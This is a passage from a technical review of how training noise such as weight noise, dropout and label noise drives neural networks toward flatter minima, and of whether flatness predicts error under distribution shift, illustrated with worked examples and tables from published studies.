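They fix this by perturbing only one layer, chosen at random, at each step. With two layers of weights, they double the variance of the noise to make up for perturbing each layer half as often. For the network a·b·x, the average penalty is then exactly (σ²/2)(a² + b²). The σ⁴ term disappears because the two random numbers are never multiplied together. With M layers, the variance has to be M times as large.

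They tested this on a regression problem with 40 examples and ten inputs, only two of which affected the target. The network had one linear hidden layer. Both versions of weight noise brought the penalised loss close to its minimum with 50 hidden units, but only the layer-by-layer version did so with 300. Ordinary weight noise can therefore fail to bring even a fairly small network to a flat minimum, although in theory it applies the right penalty.

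### Label noise and movement across the valley

Label noise adds a fresh random number to each target yᵢ at every step. The sum of second derivatives with respect to this noise does not depend on the weights, so there is no drift on the 1/(ασ²) scale. On the slower scale of 1/α² steps, the weights drift steadily towards lower plain curvature. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) proved this for small step sizes. Earlier work had established it only for a number of steps proportional to α^(−1.6), which is too few for the weights to move a noticeable distance when α is small.

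Label noise differs from gradient noise in the direction it pushes the weights. It changes the gradient only along the vectors ∇f(xᵢ), which all point across the valley at a perfect fit. The weights therefore jitter from side to side, but the noise does not directly push them along the valley. Because the valley changes width, the gradients that pull the weights back are not quite perpendicular to it, and on average they have a small component towards the wider part. With the loss used here, the resulting drift lowers 1/(4N) times plain curvature, where N is the number of training examples, so the drift is slower with more examples.

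On a·b·x one line of algebra shows the effect. Suppose that the loss at some step depends on the weights only through their product, and let G be its derivative with respect to that product. The step changes a to a − αGb and b to b − αGa, so that

a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − α²G²)

Unless it is very large, any step with a nonzero G brings the two weights closer to balance, whether it raises or lowers their product. Under label noise, G² averages about σ²/N, so the imbalance halves roughly every 0.7N/(α²σ²) steps.

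The same identity applies to dropout and DropConnect, because their noisy losses also depend only on ab. So they do move (4, 1) towards (2, 2), but on the slower time scale. With normally distributed dropout factors, G² averages about 16σ². For α = 0.01 and σ² = 0.01, the imbalance halves in about 43,000 steps, compared with 3,500 for weight noise. Factors that are either zero or constant reduce the imbalance much more slowly still, because dropping the network's only hidden unit makes the gradient zero. The advantage of weight noise shrinks as the step size grows, so the division between kinds of noise holds only for small steps.

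This kind of flattening can happen without noise. *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026) presents a method that sets each step size so that the weights overshoot to the other side of the valley, with slight damping so that the loss still falls to zero. On the loss ½(ab − 1)², the method moves the weights from (2, 1) towards (1, 1), the flattest point. The identity explains this movement, since every overshoot leaves G nonzero. If an experiment changes the step size along with the noise, the step size could therefore cause flattening that seems to come from the noise.

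Label noise also provides a case where lower plain curvature can improve predictions. In the linear model with squared weights, its penalty is again of the lasso type. Li and colleagues prove that if only k of d inputs matter, training with label noise recovers the right function from a number of examples proportional to k ln d, while plain gradient descent from a large starting point needs a number proportional to d. The result concerns in-distribution error and depends on the target being sparse.

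### Uneven noise and sharper solutions

The result for label noise requires every target to be equally noisy. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* what can happen when some targets are noisier than others. They study linear networks of any depth, trained on random batches with noisy labels. No network in their model can fit the labels perfectly, so batch noise persists at the minimum, whereas it vanishes there in Shalova and colleagues' setting.

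Xu and colleagues start from an earlier finding that batch training approximately minimises the loss plus α/4 times the mean squared gradient of a batch. Among equally good solutions, training therefore tends towards the one whose gradients fluctuate least. They prove that this is also the flattest solution, measured by plain curvature, when the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across the outputs. When the noise is uneven, training can end at a sharper solution, and there is no upper limit on how sharp it can be.

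Adding a second output to a·b·x reproduces their result. Let the outputs be a₁bx and a₂bx, with targets 4x and 0 plus noise of variance s₁ and s₂. The best fit has a₁b = 4 and a₂ = 0. There,

plain curvature = 2b² + a₁²

gradient fluctuation ∝ (s₁ + s₂)b² + s₁a₁²

If s₁ = s₂, the two expressions are proportional, and training selects the lowest possible plain curvature, about 11.3. If the second output is 99 times as noisy as the first, the fluctuation is smallest at b² = 0.4, where plain curvature is 40.8. With a noisy second output, a large b increases the fluctuation, so training shrinks b and enlarges a₁ to keep the fit.

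Xu and colleagues report the same tendency in nonlinear networks, including small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Switching from batches to the full data set stopped the sharpening, as expected if batch noise caused it.

A regression network with one output cannot have noise that is uneven across outputs, so in this model it always ends at the flattest solution. A similar problem could still arise if the labels are noisier for some inputs than for others, as when a household's heating demand is harder to measure on cold days. The noise in the weight updates would then no longer match the Hessian, and the drift might not lower plain curvature.

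## Whether networks trained with noise end in flatter minima

For small steps and weak noise, the theory predicts that weight noise lowers plain curvature, that dropout and DropConnect lower weight-relative curvature in part or in full, and that gradient noise causes no steady drift. Experiments on trained networks can check these predictions, but few involve regression, and many measure flatness in a way that matches neither kind of curvature.

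### How people measure flatness

The most familiar method is to plot a slice through the loss surface. An experimenter picks a random direction d, moves the trained weights w along it, and plots the loss L(w + td) against the distance t. Using two directions gives a surface instead of a curve. The direction is usually scaled to the size of the weights. Filter normalisation does this separately for each filter (a block of weights that an image network applies at every position), rescaling the matching part of d to the filter's length. In a fully connected network, each layer counts as one filter.

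For small t, the average rise over many random directions in a fully connected network is

(t²/2) × Σ over layers (mean squared weight in the layer × trace of H over the layer's weights)

This sum resembles weight-relative curvature, but it multiplies each second derivative by the layer's average squared weight instead of the weight's own square. In the two-unit example from the theory, dropout halved weight-relative curvature from 32 to 16 but raised this sum from 16 to 39, so slices would make the dropout network look sharper.

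A single slice can also miss the steep directions. In a·b·x at (4, 1), each layer has only one weight, so a normalised direction is either (4, 1) or (4, −1), up to sign. At t = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.35 along the first and by 0.0008 along the second. Larger networks have the same problem. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reviews research in which most eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero and a few are large. In a network with 150 weights, the largest eigenvalue contributes on average only 1/150 of its value to the curvature along a random direction. Some researchers therefore slice along the Hessian's eigenvectors.

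To find the largest eigenvalue, a program repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H, rescaling it each time, until the vector points in the direction of greatest curvature. The program never has to store H, because it can compute each product from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points.

A similar method estimates the trace by drawing a vector v whose entries are 1 or −1 at random and computing vᵀHv. The contributions from the off-diagonal entries of H cancel on average, which leaves the trace. But a single draw can be far off. It gives 25 or 9 at (4, 1), where the trace is 17, and 16 or 0 at (2, 2), where the trace is 8. One draw at each point can therefore rank them in the wrong order, if it gives 9 at (4, 1) and 16 at (2, 2). Multiplying each entry of v by the corresponding weight makes this an estimate of weight-relative curvature.

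Small regression networks with ReLU units do not need such an estimate. Their plain curvature is the average squared gradient of the output, so with twenty training examples a program computes only twenty gradients. Multiplying each squared derivative by the square of its weight gives the weight-relative curvature from the same gradients.

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures*, surveyed the loss surface as a whole instead of the area around one trained network. Their walks start at random weights and head downhill, with a random step size for each weight. They plotted every point on a walk by its loss and the length of its gradient, and used the eigenvalues of the Hessian to distinguish minima from saddles and flat areas. For XOR, a classification task with four examples, networks with two hidden units had local minima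 at three different loss values above the best one, while networks with twenty had none. Wider networks also had more flat directions. On handwritten digits, the points fell into a group with steep gradients and a group with shallow ones, and the steep group generally had higher error on new data. This method can show what kinds of minima a small network has, but not where a training method ends up, because the walks are designed not to settle. Bosman and colleagues also did not study training noise.

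### Noise left on and unequal training loss

Dropout changes the loss surface while it is on. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the average loss under dropout has exactly 1/(1−p) times the plain curvature of the loss without dropout, where p is the drop probability. At p = 0.5, the same weights therefore appear twice as sharp. Comparing the sharpness of networks trained with and without dropout requires measuring both with dropout off.

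Unequal training loss is harder to avoid. In the network a·b·x, 50% dropout reduces the product ab to 2, so the network predicts half the target. It is flatter only for this reason, since the lowest possible plain curvature is 4 when ab = 2 and 8 for a perfect fit.

Some measures depend directly on the training loss. Interval flatness is the width of the region, along a given direction, in which the loss stays below twice its value at the minimum. If the loss at the minimum is L₀ and the curvature in that direction is h, the width is

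2√(2L₀/h)

A network with a hundred times the training loss therefore looks ten times as wide at the same curvature, and a network that fits perfectly has zero width. Interval flatness is a poor way to compare networks, though it can be used to compare directions within one network.

### Dropout and flatter slices

Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021), in *Dropout in training neural networks*, compared slices of the loss around networks trained with and without dropout. They used all the training examples in every step, so the choice of batch added no noise. Three of the four tasks were image classification and the other was English-to-German translation. All four used cross-entropy, and none was regression.

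| Network | Training data | Test accuracy with dropout (%) | Test accuracy without (%) | Did the dropout network fit closely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | 98.7 | 98.1 | Yes |
| VGG-9 | 2,048 CIFAR-10 images | 60.6 | 59.2 | Yes |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 images | 54.7 | 34.1 | No |
| Transformer | 2,048 Multi30k sentences | 49.3 | 34.7 | No |

The slices were flatter with dropout in all four cases. The first two cases are more convincing because both versions of each network reached a training loss near zero. In the other two, the dropout networks did not fit their training data closely, so the poorer fit could explain part of the difference. The ResNet-20 slice also covered the weights of only one layer. Overconfidence cannot easily explain the results, since it should make the networks without dropout look flatter, at least close to the minimum.

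The same four comparisons appear again in Zhang and Xu (2022), *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, so the two papers are not independent confirmations. The later paper adds a regression case. It is a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units and one input, fitted to

½ReLU(−x − ⅓) + ½ReLU(x − ⅓)

The curve has a flat middle and a rising line on each side. The loss rose more slowly along a random direction around the network trained with dropout. This result covers only one direction in one small problem, but the experiment is the closest of these to the main case.

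Most of Zhang and Xu's other regression experiments concern the fitted function rather than curvature. They trained networks of 1,000 units with an S-shaped activation to fit the sum of two S-shaped steps. With dropout of 10% of the units, the incoming weights of the hidden units gathered along a few directions, an effect they call condensation, and the fitted curve oscillated less between the training points. Training on random batches of two examples did not produce this effect. In another test, the target came from a network with two hidden units and six adjustable numbers. Networks trained with dropout had low test error with more than about six training examples, but networks trained without it did badly.

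One of these experiments supports the idea of drift along a valley. Zhang and Xu trained a network without noise until its loss was small, then switched on dropout. The weights moved from that solution to a condensed one. The same thing happened when they added dropout's explicit penalty to the loss instead of using dropout, so the average effect of the noise was enough to cause the movement.

### Two penalty terms and a theorem about curvature

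Zhang and Xu separate two terms that dropout adds to the loss on average. The first, R₁, is the explicit penalty on the squared contributions of the hidden units. The second is

R₂ = (α/4) × the average squared length of the gradient under dropout

R₂ comes from taking steps of finite size, so it disappears as the step size α shrinks, while R₁ does not.

In a classifier with 1,000 hidden units, trained on the first 1,000 MNIST digits, replacing dropout with R₁ gave almost the same test accuracy as dropout, and so did keeping dropout but subtracting R₂. Adding R₂ alone improved accuracy only marginally. In a related test with a step size of 0.005, ordinary training reached 79% accuracy, while dropout and R₁ each exceeded 88%.

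A plot of the loss along the straight line between two trained networks showed flatter minima from training with R₁, dropout's explicit penalty, than from training with R₂, the term that depends on step size. In this classifier, most of dropout's flattening therefore came from the explicit penalty rather than the step size.

Zhang and Xu also prove a theorem about plain curvature in the main network. If the weights fit the data perfectly and R₁ can still fall, then following the gradient of L + R₁ makes plain curvature fall. The theorem covers only the first instant, so it does not establish that dropout ends at a minimum with lower plain curvature. At first, R₁ shrinks the contributions of the hidden units, which takes the weights out of the valley and lowers curvature by making the predictions too small. The ordinary loss then pulls the weights back. By the time they have drifted along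 the valley to even out the contributions, plain curvature can be higher than at the start, as in the two-unit example, where dropout raised it from 17 to 19.5.

### More noise in steeper directions

Other evidence comes from the directions in which dropout pushes the weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier with two hidden layers of 50 units on 10,000 MNIST digits, then froze the weights. They computed 3,000 gradients, each with a different dropout draw, and found the directions in which these gradients varied most. The loss surface, as measured by interval flatness, was narrower in directions where the gradients varied more. They found the same pattern in the variation among 3,000 successive weight settings recorded during training, and again in ResNet-20 and the transformer.

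They checked the result using the eigenvectors of the Hessian, H. The variance of the dropout noise along each eigenvector rose with the curvature in that direction, roughly as a power law. They also found that the trace of HΣ, where Σ is the covariance of the gradients under dropout, was much larger throughout training than it would be for noise of the same total variance spread evenly over all the weights. In this last test, however, they trained the network without dropout and added it only to sample the noise, so they did not measure the noise along the path that training with dropout would take.

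*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the result a theoretical basis for networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error. It approximates dropout training as a random process that follows the gradient of the loss plus R₁, with added noise of covariance Σ. Under several approximations, Σ and the Hessian are sums of the same matrices with different weights, so they should point in similar directions. However, the Hessian here belongs to the noise-averaged loss, which includes the dropout penalty. The paper's experiments still use classifiers.

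Noise that points across a valley does not by itself determine where along the valley the weights end up. The match between noise and curvature, which has been given as a reason why dropout finds flat minima, is therefore not enough to explain it. In the network a·b·x, the gradient for any dropout draw is a multiple of (b, a), the steepest direction of the Hessian, so the match is perfect at (4, 1), (2, 2) and every other point in the valley. Yet the dropout penalty is the same at all these points, and the noise moves the weights towards (2, 2) only on the slow time scale.

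The noise that arises from random batches has a similar structure. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) measured it in image classifiers. Within a single fully connected layer, the noise variance along an eigenvector was proportional to the curvature raised to a power γ. This exponent was close to 1 with squared error and reached about 1.4 with cross-entropy. At γ = 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance.

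A short calculation explains the value of γ for squared error. The gradient from example i is eᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where eᵢ is the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Near a minimum, the gradient noise from batches of size B therefore has a covariance equal to the average of eᵢ²∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ divided by B. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the direction of the gradients, this covariance is the Hessian times the mean squared error divided by B, so γ is 1. With cross-entropy, the examples with the greatest curvature also tend to line up with the steepest directions of the whole loss surface. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each example's largest eigenvalue with the average, γ fell towards 1.

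Batch noise and dropout noise are both larger in steep directions, but only dropout produced condensation in the regression experiments. Dropout's explicit penalty explains this difference better than the direction of the noise does, because batch sampling has no such penalty.

### Weight noise at the edge of stability

*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports direct measurements of the Hessian under weight noise. It studies variational learning, which trains a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. If the distribution is normal with a fixed spread, training its centre is the same as training with weight noise. Each step averages the gradient over K noise draws, with K = 1 in the standard version.

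Their explanation relies on large steps. When people train a network by plain gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian often rises until it reaches about 2/α and then hovers there, a state called the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss, a higher eigenvalue would make the weights overshoot by more each time. Weight noise makes overshooting more likely, so it lowers the limit. For a quadratic loss, Ghosh and colleagues derive a formula for the new limit λ, which is equivalent to solving

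λ + (σ²/(Kg²))λ³ = 2/α

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and g is the gradient in the direction concerned. With α = 0.1 the limit without noise is 20. If g = 1 and σ = 0.1, it falls to 10 with one draw per step and to about 16 with ten. It also changes during training because the gradient does.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer. They trained with squared error even though the task was classification, so the networks could not become flat just by growing more confident. In all three, the largest eigenvalue was lower and test accuracy was higher with weight noise than with plain gradient descent. In the fully connected network, they also varied the noise at step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Stronger noise and fewer draws per step each lowered the eigenvalue further, though some combinations made training diverge.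 Noise with more frequent extreme values also lowered it. They compared the final weights of each run, so if strong noise left the fit less complete, that could explain part of the difference.

Averaging over more noise draws makes each step less random but leaves the explicit penalty unchanged, as in Wei and colleagues' experiments with dropout. Since fewer draws led to flatter solutions, the randomness must have contributed to the flattening. The theory of slow drift with small steps covers only the penalty, so it probably describes only part of the effect of weight noise at the step sizes people use.

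### Networks that withstand changes to their weights

In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) wanted flat minima because some low-power chips store weights as physical quantities that drift and vary, so networks on them have to work with slightly wrong weights. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-100 with weight noise or SAM, then tested them with random changes to the weights. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so a network could not become more tolerant simply by enlarging its weights.

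Stronger training noise gave visibly flatter minima in two-dimensional slices of both the training loss and the test loss. The table gives the test accuracy for different strengths of noise in the weights at test time. Each figure for a nonzero noise strength is an average over ten noise draws and three trained networks.

| Training | No change to the weights (%) | Noise 0.02 (%) | Noise 0.05 (%) | Noise 0.07 (%) |
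|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Weight noise 0.02 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 50.1 |
| Weight noise 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Weight noise 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| SAM, radius 0.3 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| SAM, radius 0.8 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 19.0 |

Training with weight noise made the networks much more tolerant of large changes to their weights, but slightly less accurate when the weights were correct. The best training noise was stronger than the test noise. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with a bound on the loss under perturbed weights. Stronger training noise increases the first part of the bound, the noisy training loss, but reduces the second part, which allows for the difference between training data and new data.

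Flatness on the training data did not reliably predict this tolerance. The network trained with weight noise of 0.05 had a flatter training minimum than any of the three plotted SAM networks, but the SAM networks with radii of 0.2 and 0.3 had flatter minima on the test data. SAM was also more accurate under small changes to the weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, training with noise of 0.08 gave the worst accuracy on the training data at every strength of perturbation, but the best accuracy on the test data. Late in training, sharpness often fell on the training data while it rose on the test data.

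In the last row of the table, training stalled because SAM, with a large radius, quickly moved the weights into a flat region where gradients were small. All the accuracies in the table are somewhat inflated, because Jacobson and colleagues kept the epoch of each run with the best test accuracy under perturbation.

### DropConnect and gradient noise

None of these experiments used DropConnect or injected gradient noise, so they don't test the theory's predictions for either. Gradient noise raised curvature in Orvieto and colleagues' simulations of the widening valley, but those simulations didn't involve a trained network.

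Small regression networks would allow a direct test with little computation. An experimenter could train the same network with each kind of noise, using the same step size, until every version reached the same training loss, then switch off the noise and compute both curvatures exactly.

| Noise | Measure | Network | Finding | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Loss along one random direction | ReLU regression network, 1,000 hidden units | Flatter than without dropout | Zhang and Xu |
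| Dropout | Filter-normalised slices | Three image classifiers and a translation network | Flatter in all four, but two dropout networks did not fit closely | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
| Dropout's penalty terms | Loss along the line between two networks | MNIST classifier, 1,000 hidden units | Flatter with R₁ than with R₂ | Zhang and Xu |
| Dropout | Variance of the noise by direction | MNIST classifier, ResNet-20 and a transformer | More noise in steeper directions | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
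| Weight noise | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | Three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with squared error | Lower than with plain gradient descent | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Weight noise | Two-dimensional slices | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Flatter with stronger noise | Jacobson and colleagues |
| Gradient noise | Curvature ‖u‖² | Simulated widening valley, not a trained network | Higher curvature | Orvieto and colleagues |
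| Batch noise (not injected) | Variance of the noise against curvature | Fully connected layers of image classifiers | Roughly proportional with squared error, steeper with cross-entropy | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |

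## Whether flatness predicts error under distribution shift

Weight noise and dropout lead some networks to flatter minima, but this helps under distribution shift only if flatter networks also make smaller errors on shifted data. The direct test is to train many networks and check whether those with higher curvature also have larger errors on shifted data. Researchers have run this test mostly on classifiers, and their results disagree even on whether the correlation is positive or negative.

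### Measuring the relation

The most detailed test is *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, in which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues examined more than 600 image and language classifiers. They mainly measured average-case sharpness, which is the average rise in training loss when the weights change at random, and worst-case sharpness, which is the largest rise within a given radius. Each measure has a standard version and an adaptive version, in which the changes are proportional to the weights. For small, normally distributed changes, average-case sharpness is proportional to plain curvature in the standard version and to weight-relative curvature in the adaptive one.

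Worst-case sharpness is harder to interpret. If training stops short of a minimum, the loss still has a slope, which determines the largest rise in loss within a small radius. Average-case sharpness avoids this problem because the slope's effects cancel for opposite changes to the weights.

A classifier can look flat just because it is confident, so Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the measurements after dividing each example's outputs by their standard deviation across the classes.

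They summarised each comparison with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A value of 0.4 means that the sharper network has the higher error in 70% of pairs. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, and measured sharpness on unaugmented training examples.

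Two hypotheses were tested: a strong one, that sharpness and error are closely correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest networks do well even if some sharp networks do too.

### Six groups of classifiers

Three of the groups are vision transformers for ImageNet, a large set of photographs:

- 56 networks trained from scratch, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. They differed in learning rate, weight decay, augmentation and whether training used dropout together with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random.
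- 54 networks trained first on a larger version of ImageNet.
- 72 networks based on CLIP, a model trained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet: the original and 71 fine-tuned versions.

The shifted test sets for these networks contain artistic renditions, sketches, photographs that classifiers find difficult, and objects photographed in unusual ways.

The language group consists of 50 copies of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in their random seeds. The shifted test, HANS, contains sentence pairs for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share the same words. This shift resembles breaking a correlation between inputs.

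Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%.

The table gives rank correlations between sharpness and error under distribution shift, so a positive value means that flatter networks tend to have lower error. The two middle columns use average-case adaptive sharpness at the smallest radius, which is roughly proportional to weight-relative curvature. The last column gives the range of correlations over all measures and radii.

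| Networks | Original outputs | Normalised outputs | All measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from scratch | −0.60 to −0.40 | 0.31 to 0.42 | −0.60 to 0.43 |
| ImageNet, larger first training set | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.11 to −0.06 | −0.53 to 0.11 |
| ImageNet, from CLIP | −0.67 to −0.26 | −0.46 to −0.33 | −0.67 to 0.26 |
| BERT | −0.31 to 0.13 | −0.46 to 0.17 | −0.58 to 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.47 | 0.07 | −0.62 to 0.24 |
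| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.63 to 0.08 |

The results supported neither hypothesis. The strongest evidence for flatness came from the networks trained from scratch. With outputs on a common scale, the flatter network had the lower error under shift in about two-thirds of pairs, though some of the flattest networks had high error. With the original outputs, the flatter network more often had the higher error, so the direction of the relationship depends on how one treats confidence.

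In the same group, worst-case sharpness with normalised outputs separated the networks trained with dropout and stochastic depth from those trained without them. The two clusters did not differ consistently in test error, which is some evidence that training noise can change sharpness without a matching change in error. Within each cluster, the networks with stronger weight decay fairly consistently had lower error under distribution shift, but sharpness did not reflect this.

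### Why sharper networks sometimes did better

The CLIP group has the most consistent results against flatness. On the four shifted test sets, 44 of the 48 correlations are negative, so the sharper networks tended to make fewer errors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correlations for the same networks lie between −0.21 and 0.20.

Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect the learning rate (the step size α). Larger steps usually lead to lower curvature because of the 2/α limit on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. They found that adaptive sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose, in the CLIP group and the CIFAR-10 groups.

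In fine-tuning, large steps also change the features that CLIP learned from its larger dataset, which work better on shifted images. A high learning rate therefore lowers sharpness and raises error under shift, so the two are negatively correlated even if neither affects the other. A network trained from scratch has no pretrained features to change, and large steps often reduce its error under shift. Since they also lower sharpness, the correlation can then be positive.

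Batch size and momentum also change the amount of noise in the updates, as does weight decay in networks with normalisation layers. Varying all of them may therefore largely amount to one test of flatness repeated, rather than several independent tests.

The learning rate cannot explain the BERT results, because those networks differ only in their seeds. With 50 unrelated pairs of values, chance alone gives correlations between −0.19 and 0.19 about 95% of the time. Most of the worst-case correlations on HANS fall in that range. On the word-overlap task, where the error varied from 45% to 95%, five of the six average-case correlations were below −0.19, and one reached −0.58. On another of the three tasks, the average-case correlations were all positive but small. All these figures come from the same 50 networks, so they are only weak evidence that flatness does harm, but they give no sign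 that it protects a network from relying on shortcuts.

### How pooling can reverse a correlation

In an invented example, an experimenter trains six regression networks, three with data augmentation and three without. Within each group of three, every network has a different learning rate.

| Training | Learning rate | Curvature | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | High | 10 | 0.40 |
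| No augmentation | Medium | 20 | 0.42 |
| No augmentation | Low | 30 | 0.44 |
| Augmentation | High | 40 | 0.30 |
| Augmentation | Medium | 50 | 0.32 |
| Augmentation | Low | 60 | 0.34 |

Within each type of training, the flatter network always does better, so the rank correlation is 1. Pooling all six networks gives 15 pairs. The flatter network does better in the six pairs within a type, but the sharper one does better in the nine pairs across types, so the correlation is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. Augmentation raises curvature and lowers error here, which hides the pattern within each type.

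Pooling can mislead in the other direction too. If the sharper network did better within each type, but one type had both lower curvature and lower error throughout, the pooled correlation would be 0.2. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that flatness helps.

The problem grows with the number of settings. If 200 networks fall into four equal groups, only about a quarter of all pairs contain two networks from the same group. The CIFAR-10 experiments had four such groups, because networks were trained with or without augmentation and with or without mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

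Among the ResNets, worst-case adaptive sharpness correlated strongly and positively with in-distribution error within each group. Over all the ResNets, the correlation at the smallest radius was 0.30 with normalised outputs and −0.36 without. On corrupted images these figures fell to 0.18 and −0.42, and the pattern within groups was less clear. The vision transformers showed no consistent correlation even within groups, except in some trained with augmentation. Mason-Williams and colleagues' classifiers showed a similar reversal when models from different training methods were pooled.

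A correlation within a group is better evidence than a pooled one, but it doesn't establish that flatness lowers error, because the learning rate varied within each group and could have changed both flatness and error.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, reduced the pooling problem by changing one training setting at a time, computing a rank correlation for each comparison and averaging the results. They trained three types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes, dropout rates and amounts of weight decay, and tested them on corrupted images and on sequences of gradually perturbed images.

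They found sharpness promising on ordinary test images, but measures that did well there did not reliably do well on the changed images. When they used each measure to pick one network from a set, sharpness was among the better choices, as were measures based on the gradient with respect to the inputs, the quantity that matters on the smoothing view. The ranking depended on the type of classifier, and no family of measures was reliable throughout.

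This is some evidence that flatness predicts error under distribution shift, but Nakai and colleagues scored most comparisons by the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on changed images. A network with 100% training accuracy and 70% accuracy on changed images has a gap of 30 points. One with 80% and 60% has a gap of 20 points, so it ranks higher even though it is less accurate on both.

### SAM on shifted data

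Training methods that seek flatness offer a different kind of evidence, because the experimenter changes the training instead of comparing networks that happen to differ. Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared SAM and seven variants with Adam, a common optimiser with adaptive step sizes. They used four classification tasks:

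- **Rotated digits.** The test images are handwritten digits turned by 60 degrees.
- **Brightened digits.** Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in training and from 1 to 2 in the test, so the inputs lie outside the training range.
- **Forest cover.** The network predicts the type of forest from 54 measurements. Training uses the places closest to water and the test uses the farthest.
- **Portraits.** The network predicts gender from school photographs taken between 1905 and 2013, with the oldest for training and the newest for the test.

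The table gives accuracy on the shifted data, in per cent.

| Training | Difference from SAM | Rotated | Brightened | Forest | Portraits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No displacement | 25.3 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 86.4 | 66.6 |
| SAM | – | 26.1 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 87.8 | 70.0 |
| ASAM | Scales the displacement to each weight | 26.1 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 69.9 |
| FisherSAM | Scales it using squared gradients | 27.2 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 88.7 | 71.4 |
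| K-SAM | Uses only the examples with the highest loss | 26.0 | 95.4 | 70.1 | 87.7 | 69.8 |
| LookSAM | Computes the displaced gradient every fifth step | 25.8 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 88.1 | 70.8 |
| FriendlySAM | Removes the part of the displacement common to all batches | 26.8 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 90.8 | 71.7 |
| ESAM | Displaces a random part of the weights and uses selected examples | 25.8 | 95.7 | 72.4 | 88.3 | 70.5 |
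| NoSAM | Displaces only the normalisation layers | 24.8 | 95.3 | 72.5 | 87.7 | 70.1 |

SAM gained 3.4 percentage points over Adam on average, and the best variant for each task gained 5.4. Schapiro and Zhao report these gains as 4.76% and 8.01% of Adam's accuracy. About two thirds of SAM's total gain came from the brightened digits. On rotated digits, every method's accuracy stayed below 28%.

In a second experiment, the networks also trained on unlabelled data from intermediate stages, such as digits turned by smaller angles, using their own predictions as labels. This raised accuracy on rotated digits to 93.8% with Adam and 94.5% with SAM. Over the four tasks, SAM's advantage shrank to 0.7 points, and several of the variants that need less computation did worse than Adam.

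The comparison favours SAM in two ways. SAM ran with a learning rate of 0.01 and Adam with 0.001, so part of the difference could come from the step size. Schapiro and Zhao also tried five radii for SAM and reported the best result for each task, while Adam had no radius to tune. FisherSAM and FriendlySAM, which share the top scores, had additional settings to tune. Schapiro and Zhao used only three random seeds. Adam may also be a weak baseline, since *Flatness Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2023) found that it is rarely the best optimiser for tasks with unseen domains.

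Even if SAM improved performance in a fair comparison, that would not show that flatness caused the improvement. Schapiro and Zhao report no curvature for their trained networks. They also list other reported effects of SAM, including fewer active ReLU units, more balanced use of features and an implicit penalty on the network's Jacobian. Any of these could lower error under distribution shift, and experiments by Wen and colleagues had already indicated that SAM does more than reduce sharpness. NoSAM adds to the doubt because it matches SAM's average although it optimizes for tolerance to changes in only a small part of the weights.

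The theory in the paper does not fill the gap. Take a network with weights w on data P and another with weights w′ on data Q. Schapiro and Zhao prove that, with high probability,

error of w on P ≤ error of w′ on Q + sharpness of w on P + sample term + C(‖w − w′‖ + W(P, Q))

Here W(P, Q) measures how far one must move the examples to turn P into Q, and C limits how fast the loss changes with the inputs, targets and weights. But a step in the proof already gives a tighter bound on the error, without the sharpness or sample terms, so the theorem is no reason to prefer a flat network. The bound multiplies the size of the shift by C, which includes sensitivity to the inputs, and this fits the smoothing view better than the flat-minima view.

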